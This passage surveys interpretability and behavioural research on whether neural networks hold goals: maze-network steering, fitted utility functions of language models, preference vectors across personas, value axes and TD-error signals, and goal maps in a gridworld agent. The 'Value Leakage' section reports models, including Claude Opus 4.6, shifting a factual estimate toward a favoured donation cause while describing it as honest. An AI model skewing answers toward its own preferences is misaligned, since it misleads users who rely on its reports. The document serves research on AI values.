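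Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network went to the cheese or the corner. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the team accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. This fits the shard theory of Alex Turner, who supervised the project. Nearby cheese seems to activate one influence on the network's behaviour, while another draws it towards the corner.

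About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the location of the cheese. The team set one of 32,768 activations to a high value at a point they chose, and the network often went there and ignored the real cheese. They measured success by the average probability of each correct step towards the chosen square, which was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

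The edits worked less well for squares farther from the route to the top right corner, and the network sometimes failed to go to the edited location, just as it sometimes fails to go to real cheese. Each steering vector also worked in only one direction. Subtracting a vector for the presence of cheese made the network less likely to approach the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top right corner drew the network toward that corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away.

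Even a successful edit retargets the network only partly. Like a false camera reading in the charger example, it makes the network behave as if the cheese were somewhere else, but the network still looks for cheese. The attraction to the corner also remains, so the edit redirects only one of the network's goals.

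## Do language models hold a utility function?

Researchers know the goals of chess and Sokoban in advance, but a chatbot has no obvious equivalent, so they have started from its choices. They ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and check whether a single utility scale accounts for the answers. The model's "preferences" here are just this pattern of choices. Some utility function fits any behaviour after the fact, so the useful test is whether a scale fitted to some of the choices predicts the rest.

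### Fitting a scale to choices

Suppose that researchers ask a model many times whether it would rather receive a horse, a kayak or a parrot, offering two at a time. Answers to the same question can vary, so the usual method, called a Thurstonian model, gives each option x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

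where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. A computer searches for the utilities that best match the observed choices. Here are two made-up sets of answers:

| Choice | Consistent answers | Circular answers |
|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak | 84% | 84% |
| Kayak over parrot | 84% | 84% |
| Horse over parrot | 98% | 16% |

If every variance is 0.5, the square root is 1, and utilities of 2 for the horse, 1 for the kayak and 0 for the parrot reproduce the consistent answers. In the circular set, the first two rows again imply that the horse is 2 points above the parrot, but the last row implies that it is 1 point below, so no single scale fits all three rows. With equal variances, the best fit gives all three options the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, which captures none of the preferences in the answers.

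If a model's preference between each pair of options were fixed at random, about a quarter of all sets of three options would produce circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. A low rate of circular preferences across hundreds of options is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

### Larger models choose more coherently

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied this method to 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They asked each question with the options in both orders and sampled several answers. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better in larger models, and circular choices fell below 1% in the largest.

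The team also tested gambles. An agent that maximises expected utility values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If receiving $100 has a utility of 3 and receiving nothing has a utility of 1, an even chance of either should have a utility of 2. Larger models came closer to this rule, both when the question stated the odds and when it didn't, as with a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, where the outcomes are wins by individual candidates.

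Linear probes could predict the fitted utilities from a model's activations as the model read a single outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Coherent choices alone are weak evidence for this. A program that always picked the longer description would never make circular choices, and its "utility" would be the number of letters. The results on gambles rule out rules this crude, but they don't rule out that a model has simply learned how good people generally consider each outcome to be. The team also found that larger models' utilities are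 more alike and suggests overlapping training data as the cause, which would fit this explanation. The probes alone don't show that the model uses these utilities to choose.

### Does the wording of the question create the preference?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes altered the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. The utilities stayed similar when the team translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the question after a long software log.

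The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first. But it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The team argues that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference, which made the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

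Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, objected to forcing models to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had claimed that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues reported that the high-level findings from this kind of comparison did not replicate when a model could also answer that it was indifferent. They also gave five leading models survey questions about values, and reversed the answer scale or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the same surveys.

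The forced choices may still reveal a real but slight leaning, which the method then makes look large. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N people from a country with the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where a measures how much the number of people matters and b depends on the country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between their citizens' lives is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. With a difference of 1.15, the rate is about 10 if a is 0.5, but only about 3 if a is 1. A ratio of ten to one could therefore come from a modest preference in a model whose choices respond weakly to numbers.

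Estimating exact amounts is a harder test than ranking options. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate in dollars what a described user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model estimates that a traveller would pay $400 for one room and $300 for another, and both cost the same, it should also estimate that the second room must become $100 cheaper before the traveller is indifferent. The models persistently gave different answers to the two kinds of question, and no single utility function fitted them. This shows that models can lack a stable scale even when the task explicitly requires one, but it doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because the models were estimating someone else's preferences.

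### Does a preferred outcome change what the model does?

People usually work harder for something they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do too. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model ranked either high or low. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promises.

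The essay written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility didn't raise the win rate, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. The models were capable of better essays, since those written with an added instruction about the importance of performing well won 76.8% of the time. The promised outcome did matter when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Those essays won only 40.5% of the time against essays with no promised outcome, which may be due more to training against helping with harm than to a general scale of utility.

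*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in economic games. Models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and the environment when answering questionnaires than when making strategic choices.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and one on the other side would send it to a bad cause. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million spots and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as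 honest.

Several models favoured certain leisure activities when a user asked for a random pick, even though the user hadn't asked what they preferred. These tended to be activities the models had rated highly in a separate conversation. In an exploratory test, models put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. However, many of the biases were small, and Betley and colleagues don't assume that a model pursues the same values everywhere.

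Much of the conflict between the two studies may come from how directly the model's work affects the outcome. In the giraffe task, the model's answer determines which cause gets the money, so the task is still a kind of choice between outcomes, while in the writing competition better work only improves the odds. The money transfer result doesn't fit this explanation well. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most capable models, which may behave differently.

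### A direction that controls choice

Behaviour can't show whether a model computes anything like a utility when it chooses. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for one inside Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered the models pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, including maths problems, real chatbot requests and harmful requests. The models had to choose one task of each pair to carry out. The team fitted a utility to each task and trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations at the end of the user's message:

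predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the activation vector, and the team calls the learned vector w the preference vector. On tasks it had not seen, the Gemma probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87. The correlation was 0.83 when the team left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the training data. For Qwen, the two correlations were 0.94 and 0.87.

A probe could predict the utilities by recognising the kinds of task that the model usually picks. To check this, the team trained another probe on the output of a separate network that encodes the meaning of text, and this second probe predicted the utilities less well. They also changed Gemma's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When a prompt began with "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", the original probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed in line with the model's choices (a correlation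 of about 0.95).

The team then steered Gemma by adding the preference vector at the tokens that described one task and subtracting it at the tokens that described the other. Depending on the sign of the steering, the model chose the first task about 1% or about 99% of the time. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. Steering only one task had about half as large an effect, and it mostly worked by making the model less likely to choose a task. When both tasks were harmless, adding the vector to one made the model only slightly more likely to choose it.

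However, Gemma can choose without this direction. Removing it from the activations left 98 to 99% of choices unchanged, and removing random directions changed more of them. Other directions probably carry enough of the same information, much as backup heads take over in GPT-2's name circuit. The steering result also failed to replicate in Qwen, where steering moved choices by only about 6 percentage points even though the probe read preferences better than it did in Gemma. Qwen routes each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, which may make it harder to steer with a single vector.

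### When the model plays a villain

Chatbots normally write as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make them adopt another persona. Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty and hates constructive work. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, added a compliant reply to each request, and read the probe's score at the end of the reply.

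On average, the harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones with no persona prompt, and 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. With the probe trained on the text-encoding network, the difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse. This suggests that Gemma's preference vector reflects how the current persona rates a task, as well as what the task is about. But the gap clearly reversed only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen, it narrowed without reversing.

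The team next tried the probe on six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian. If the probe had learned only what the default assistant prefers, it should predict another persona's preferences no better than the assistant's own utilities do. It did better for every persona. For example, the evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's and 0.24 with the probe's predictions. This is clear evidence that the personas share some machinery, though a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences.

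Steering transferred much better. Across the six personas, the same vector shifted how often the model chose the steered task from about 5% to about 95%. It could make the evil persona choose a helpful task, so the vector doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. In open-ended conversation, adding the vector made the evil persona's replies more evil, while the default assistant's replies stayed at the bottom of the evilness scale.

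Some people suspect that a single agent with preferences of its own plays every persona. If so, probes trained on different personas might all lean towards that agent's preferences. Gilg and colleagues found that each probe leaned mainly towards the persona it was trained on. After accounting for this, the assistant's preferences were no more prominent than those of several other personas. They found no sign of a hidden agent, but testing six prompted personas can't rule one out, especially if its preferences matter only in unusual situations.

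Personas created by further training gave mixed results. In a small Llama model, a probe trained on the ordinary version predicted the preferences of all the retrained characters better than the ordinary version's utilities did. But when the team trained Qwen to be a sadist, probes hardly transferred between the ordinary and sadistic versions, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. Training may therefore give a model new preferences that it represents differently.

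### One axis for "good" and "true"

Gilg and colleagues trained their probe only on choices between tasks, but it also gave true statements higher scores than false ones. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) had already argued in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that models judge what is good and what is true along a shared direction.

They recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-14B as it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which the activations varied most. In a middle layer, a statement's position along this direction correlated with the model's verdict at 0.89. They then compared this direction with directions from two other tasks. In the first, the model judged whether words such as "gain" and "loss" were positive, and the words' positions along the two directions correlated at 0.964. In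 the second, it judged whether statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'" were true, and the statements' positions along the original direction and a direction for truth correlated at 0.995.

The items in each task fall into two groups, such as true and false, so any two directions that separate the groups well will give a high correlation, even if they differ in other ways. Those figures may therefore overstate how similar the directions are.

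Steering gives better evidence of a shared mechanism. Moving the activations along the direction changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative. It also changed the model's factual answers and the reasoning it wrote before them. For example, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h" to support the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet. Lu and colleagues found similar effects in all eight models they tested.

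The direction may represent agreement more than goodness, since in most of the tasks the model had to endorse or reject something. In smaller models, it matched the model's own answers better than the truth. But steering also shifted choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" when the prompt contained no meaningful question, but not between "apple" and "banana". A broad sense of "positive" fits these results better than agreement alone. The model could use it in many kinds of judgment, but it wouldn't determine what the model should be positive about.

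### A score is not yet an objective

If someone made one route look shorter than it was in the charger example, the search program would take that route, but its goal would still be to reach the charger. Steering Gemma's preference vector similarly changes a task's score without changing whatever standard produced the score. The vector is therefore good evidence that Gemma evaluates tasks, but it doesn't reveal an objective that someone could read or replace.

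The experiment suggests that Gemma compares options, because changing their scores changes which one it picks. The activations already encode the result by the end of the user's message. When Gilg and colleagues copied activations from that point into a prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order, the choice flipped in 84% of cases. It still flipped in 31% of cases when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, so the activations partly encode just the position of the chosen task.

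But the user supplies both options. Gemma doesn't have to come up with them or predict what each would lead to, as a system that searches over outcomes would. Learned associations could produce the scores, such as a low one for fraud and a high one for storytelling, and the model would then only need to compare them. The Sokoban network comes much closer to search because it builds and revises paths before it moves.

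How the tasks rank also depends on the persona. If a short description of a villain can reverse the order of harmful and harmless tasks, the ranking is at most an objective of the character the network is currently producing, not a fixed objective of the whole network.

Someone who thinks that models have utility functions could reply that this hardly matters in practice. Nearly everyone talks to the default assistant, so its preferences are the ones that will affect the world. On this view, the persona results even support a general objective. One mechanism scores the options against a standard, and a prompt can replace that standard and so change the model's choices, which is roughly what retargetability means. The giraffe estimates show that the assistant's values can influence its answers even when nobody asks about those values, and coherence has increased with model size.

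This is a good argument for taking the assistant's preferences seriously, but a weaker one for a single utility function. Retargetability requires changing only the model's standard of success, and a persona prompt also changes its tone, self-description and apparent beliefs. The low correlation for the evil persona suggests that much of that persona's standard is represented elsewhere. In Zhou and Ackerman's tests, even models with no special persona did no better work for the outcomes they ranked highest.

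Stronger evidence would come from changing what a model values and finding that its choices, estimates and effort all change to match. Mazeika and colleagues did something close to the first step when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of US citizens. Training raised the model's agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open-ended questions, the retrained model gave the answer with the highest utility 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before. The new preferences therefore predicted its open-ended answers nearly as well as the old ones had, but neither set predicted most of the answers in a model this small.

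## Do language models estimate their own chance of success?

Gemma's preference vector scores tasks before the model starts one. A system that pursues a goal also benefits from estimating how well it is doing as it works, so that it can decide whether to keep or abandon its approach. Researchers have used definitions from reinforcement learning to look for such estimates inside language models.

### Value and temporal-difference error

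The value of a state is the reward that a system can expect from that point onwards. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value of a half-written solution is the probability that the model will go on to answer correctly:

V(s) = E[final reward | s]

Here s is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the amount by which one step turns out better or worse than expected:

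δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is any reward received during the step, s′ is the new state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

Suppose a model has to find the probability of drawing two red balls in a row from a bag of three red and two blue, without putting the first ball back. The right answer is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10. With γ = 1 and made-up values, a solution that goes right and then wrong might look like this:

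| Latest step | Value afterwards | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing written yet) | 0.6 | |
| "The first ball is red with probability 3/5." | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| "The second is also red with probability 3/5." | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| "The answer is 9/25." | 0 | −0.1 |

The large negative error comes when the model makes the mistake, before anyone marks the answer. If the model had then written "Wait, one red ball is gone", the value might have risen from 0.1 to 0.9, a TD error of +0.8. Many learning algorithms improve their estimates by adding a small fraction of the TD error, δ, to V(s) after each step.

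### TD errors in Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of such signals in a large language model playing simple games. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, they had Llama 3 70B choose left or right twice per round. The first choice never earned a reward but determined which rewards the second could earn. The model often learned the best moves from the rounds in its prompt, while the 8-billion-weight version played at about chance. A learning rule based on TD errors predicted the 70B model's choices better than one based only on immediate rewards.

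The team then trained sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reproduce their input activations. One feature in layer 34 of 80 correlated at 0.58 with the learning rule's TD errors. Setting this feature to zero made Llama play worse and less like the rule.

Similar features appeared in a task without rewards, in which Llama read a random walk through a network of named places and predicted the next one. TD errors can also help a system learn which places tend to follow which, and one feature had a correlation of 0.60 with errors of this kind. Setting the best-matching feature to zero lowered the accuracy of Llama's predictions from 24.3% to 18.9%, so a TD-like signal can help with prediction even when there are no rewards.

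Demircan and colleagues studied one model, trained separate autoencoders for each task and did not trace how Llama computes the signal. A transformer could in principle compute such a signal. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes weights, devised by Jiuqi Wang and colleagues, that make each layer perform one round of TD learning on the history in the prompt.

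### An axis built from guessing games

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal that works outside games. They used Qwen3-8B and 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash. The player learns only whether each attempt succeeded (+1) or failed (−1). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's part, which let the team decide when the player discovered the criterion.

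The team took the first paragraph written after the discovery, which in their example is "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Success is assured once the dash appears, so they averaged Qwen's activations over the words after the dash and subtracted the average over the words before it. The value axis is the mean of these differences across conversations. To score a piece of text, they measured how closely Qwen's activations on it aligned with the axis.

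On 25 new criteria, the axis separated words after the point of success from words before it with an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The axis therefore doesn't depend on particular criteria. But in both the old and new examples, words after the point of success also come later in the paragraph, so position could account for some of the accuracy. The axis may also include quirks of its construction, as Jiang and colleagues accept, so tests on other tasks are more informative.

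The team had Qwen answer 455 questions from AIME, a difficult US mathematics competition, and then asked it whether each answer was correct. Its activations just before it replied separated the answers it was confident about from the others with an AUROC above 0.75. Solutions in which Qwen backtracked, using phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck", had lower scores on average, even among solutions of similar length. The score also fell sharply just before Qwen backtracked.

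The results for code were less clear. Working solutions usually scored higher than damaged versions. The difference was large when the team shuffled the lines but much smaller when it introduced logical bugs. Replacing variable names with single letters lowered the score more than logical bugs did. Short names make code harder to read but don't normally stop it from working, so the axis partly reflects how good the code looks.

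### What steering changes

Adding the axis to Qwen's activations made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether a partial solution would reach the right answer, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The effects reversed when Qwen was asked whether the answer would be incorrect, so steering didn't simply make "yes" more likely. A general sense of "positive", like the one found in earlier steering experiments on judgments of goodness and truth, could still explain both results.

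Steering also affected how Qwen worked. Adding the axis made it backtrack less and write shorter programs with fewer comments, while subtracting the axis made it backtrack more and fill its programs with rambling explanations. This is good evidence that the axis influences whether the model persists, rather than only recording its progress.

Making a model more confident doesn't necessarily make its answers better. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered models to be more or less confident just after they proposed an answer. Raising confidence made them less likely to recover from wrong answers but at least as likely to keep right ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Lowering confidence made them slightly more likely to recover from wrong answers.

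No single direction seems to account for backtracking. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), a direction taken from a model before reasoning training triggered backtracking in the same model after that training. The direction didn't work by directly promoting words such as "wait", but probes showed that it couldn't fully explain when the model backtracks.

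*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) found a similar direction with a different method. It trained several models in a maze whose symbols had no obvious good or bad associations, then compared their activations on rewarded and punished paths. Steering towards the punished side produced uncertainty, refusals and excessive backtracking. Steering had the same effects in models that had never trained on the maze, so the maze training seems to have used a representation that already existed.

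### Confidence without desire

Jiang and colleagues found that training a model to prefer something raised that thing's score on the value axis, but they did not find that raising an option's score made the model choose it. If the axis represented what the model wants, both effects should occur.

Researchers trained 50 copies of Qwen, each to prefer a different word, such as "dolphin", when asked to pick from a short list. Training raised the rate at which the copies chose their preferred word from 27% to 88%. The researchers then placed each option in the model's reply and measured the option's score. The preferred word scored highest in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards.

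The change carried over to unrelated work. Models told to use their preferred word in variable and function names wrote code with fewer comments, as they did under positive steering. Words that other copies had learned to avoid had the opposite effect. Training a model to prefer a word can therefore make it more confident about a program that contains the word.

But when the preferred word appeared in the user's list, training barely changed its score. Adding the value axis to an option in the list also did not make the original Qwen model choose that option more often. By contrast, steering tasks in this way with Gemma's preference vector had switched almost every choice.

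Steering can fail simply because the method doesn't work at that position. To check this, the team built a second direction by comparing paragraphs written after the first positive feedback with paragraphs written just before it. Adding this direction to an option raised the rate at which Qwen chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%. So the method could modestly influence choices, but the value axis did not. Most likely, the axis tracks Qwen's confidence in what it is writing, and something else makes an option attractive. The training results also fit this explanation, since the models chose their preferred word far more often than the axis ranked it highest.

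Other directions do seem to affect choice. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers steered models along a direction for good and bad experiences during a visit to a zone, and the models' choices followed the steering. It made little difference whose visit it was, so this direction may not represent the model's own experience either.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Jiang and colleagues looked for one direction across the whole residual stream. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) asked how few individual entries of the residual stream are enough to predict success. They call these entries neurons, though they are not units inside an MLP.

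The team trained a small neural network as a probe, using TD errors to make its estimates consistent from one token to the next. They then removed the inputs to which the probe gave the least weight. With less than 1% of the inputs left, the probe was about as good as before at predicting, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. The team called the remaining inputs value neurons.

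These predictions were not very accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length, which can be measured without access to the model, gave 0.62 and did better than the value neurons for one of the models. The probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.8 at the end of a finished answer, when much more information is available.

The ablation results were more dramatic. A version of Qwen-2.5-7B normally solved 75.2% of MATH500, a set of competition problems. The team set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time, from layer 2 to layer 5. Accuracy fell to 20.3% on average, and to 1.2% in the worst case. Zeroing random neurons left the average at 74.6%. The team also tested layer 2 on other tasks:

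| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Value neurons zeroed in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the neurons are specific to reward. I doubt it shows that much. A student can solve a problem without knowing whether the solution will succeed, so losing only that estimate shouldn't make nearly every answer wrong. The neurons probably carry other information that the calculation needs. A maths solution is also much longer than a recalled fact, so small errors have more time to build up. The factual tests also covered only layer 2, where maths was damaged less than in the other layers.

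Xu and colleagues say that these experiments are not conclusive causal evidence. A probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons may overlap with entries that have unusually large activations, which can be important for reasons unrelated to reward. In layer 2, zeroing components chosen by four methods for finding such outliers lowered MATH500 accuracy by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 points for zeroing the value neurons. This makes large activations a less likely explanation in that layer, but the check didn't cover the layers with the worst damage. Xu and colleagues also credit an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results, but don't report its findings.

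To estimate TD errors, the team stopped solutions at the end of each paragraph and had the model finish them several times from there. They used the share of correct endings as an estimate of the value, and the change in that estimate from one paragraph to the next as the TD error. They call the entries that best predict this error dopamine neurons, because some dopamine-releasing neurons in animal brains respond to reward prediction errors. In the published examples, one such entry peaks when the model finds a crucial step and dips when the model makes a mistake.

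Those examples are much clearer than the average result. Even when the team kept only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, the correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.28 across the layers of the 7-billion-weight model. The probe still helped select better paragraphs. When three models each wrote four candidates for every next paragraph and the probe picked one, they solved an average of 72.3% of MATH500, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random.

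### Progress or just difficulty?

A probe can predict a model's success by detecting which questions are hard, without any information about how the model is doing on them. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that activations from before a model wrote anything predicted whether it would solve a programming task, but the length of the prompt also predicted this better than chance.

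*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested whether models have special knowledge of their own abilities. It trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which questions each of them would answer correctly. Neither had an advantage in predicting its own results, and when the models could see the answers, Qwen judged the correctness of Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. This suggests much of what looks like self-knowledge is knowledge about questions and answers. This finding may not extend to every kind of self-prediction, since *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on their own behaviour predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models could.

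Comparing two attempts at the same question controls for difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that run the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to a prediction that already accounted for difficulty, but they could still help distinguish a right attempt from a wrong one at the same question. Together with the drop before Qwen backtracks, this is some evidence of a signal that tracks progress as well as difficulty.

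### How general is the signal?

The value axis was built from word games but also works on mathematics and code, which a separate confidence rule for each subject would not explain. An axis built the same way in a 49-billion-weight Nemotron model reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on new criteria, although the main steering experiments used only Qwen3-8B. Xu and colleagues' value neurons overlap between datasets far more than they would by chance. A probe trained on MATH500 also predicted success on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.69, again only slightly better than question length (0.66).

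After Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen on school maths problems, the signal rose for correct answers to new problems from the same collection, but not for answers to a different set of maths problems. Among real chatbot requests, the signal was high for those asking Qwen to extract facts from a passage and low for questions such as "is Taiwan China?" The version without post-training showed no such pattern. Qwen therefore seems to have a signal of confidence shared across many subjects, but what raises it depends on the subject and on training.

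### Confidence in whose goal?

The value axis could estimate the chance of success at whatever goal the prompt sets, without reflecting a goal of the model's own, much as a car's navigation system estimates the arrival time for whatever destination the driver enters. In the guessing games, the user sets the criterion for success, and in AIME, the question does.

Training on text alone could produce such a signal. People tend to write "wait" or start again when they notice a mistake, so a model that tracks how well a piece of writing is going will predict the next words better, even if success is not its goal. This would explain why directions related to backtracking exist before reasoning training. Xu and colleagues likewise found that a model's value neurons overlapped considerably before and after reinforcement learning.

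The preferred words are the best evidence for something closer to a standing objective than a criterion typed by a user. The prompt asked only which item stood out, so the standard that favoured "dolphin" came from training, and it continued to affect the model's confidence while it wrote code. However, the model has also learned to expect its preferred words in its own replies. The axis may rise because the text is going as expected, as it did on familiar kinds of maths problem, rather than because the word counts as a success.

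## Can a goal be located inside a model that pursues it?

The researchers had trained Qwen to prefer certain words, so they knew what to look for. The same approach works for larger goals. If experimenters give a model a goal, in its prompt or through training, they can check whether a search inside the model finds it.

### Finding the way across a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, on a task much like the robot's in the charger example. Each prompt showed a grid with walls, the model's position and a goal square, and included instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned briefly in writing before each move.

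The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Walls lowered accuracy more than grid size did, from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes without loops. Most squares in such a maze have about two ways out and only one leads to the goal, so picking an open direction at random would be right about half the time.

The model's decline on grids with walls doesn't favour either explanation. The camera program would also do perfectly on open grids and struggle with walls, and so would a program that searches, if it ran out of time. The team had set the model's reasoning effort to low, and with more effort the model failed to finish reasoning about the hardest grids within 10,000 tokens.

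The team also reflected and rotated the grids, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect across 300 pairs of grids. This counts against rules tied to one layout, such as "move right, then up", though the camera program would pass this test too. The test could also miss some biases, such as a model being worse at moving left than right. If the routes in the original grids already ran in all directions equally often, that model would have the same average score before and after a reflection.

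In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials. A system with a goal should take such intermediate steps, although the model had been told in the prompt that it must get the key first.

The team then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of trials, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Few of its moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time.

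A system that only minimised its steps would ignore a useless key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't fully suppress this association when the prompt sets a different goal. If so, this is a heuristic that competes with the stated goal, much like the maze network's tendency to head for the top right corner. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it described how keys work even when there was no door.

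The model's skill was also uneven, as we would expect if it relied on heuristics. When the team hid parts of the grid until the model came near them, it retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model of late 2025, made the same mistakes. The team suspects that the models had not trained on similar problems.

### A blurred map and a short plan

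Arghal and colleagues looked for the goal inside GPT-OSS-20B by recording its activations just before and just after its written reasoning. They used a probe to predict, from these activations and a square's coordinates, whether the square held a wall, the goal, the model or nothing.

Before the model began reasoning, a nonlinear probe of its activations correctly identified roughly 70% of squares. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Even on the largest grids, the nonlinear probe's estimates of the model's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, but it recovered the walls poorly. The activations therefore held an approximate map of the grid that was most accurate about the positions of the model and its goal.

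After the reasoning, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to read. Another probe predicted the next ten moves together. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning worked better, but the probe got all of the first five right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but a probe could beat that without reading any plan, because routes often continue in the same direction. These results suggest that the model works out its route mostly in writing and then keeps little more than the next step in its activations.

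The model may have made some of its mistakes by pursuing its goal competently with a faulty map. The team calculated the best moves on the map that the probe recovered, and on average 58% of the model's wrong moves were right on that map. But the model's moves were right on the real grid about 87% of the time and on the recovered map only 82.5% of the time, so the model must have used information that the probe missed.

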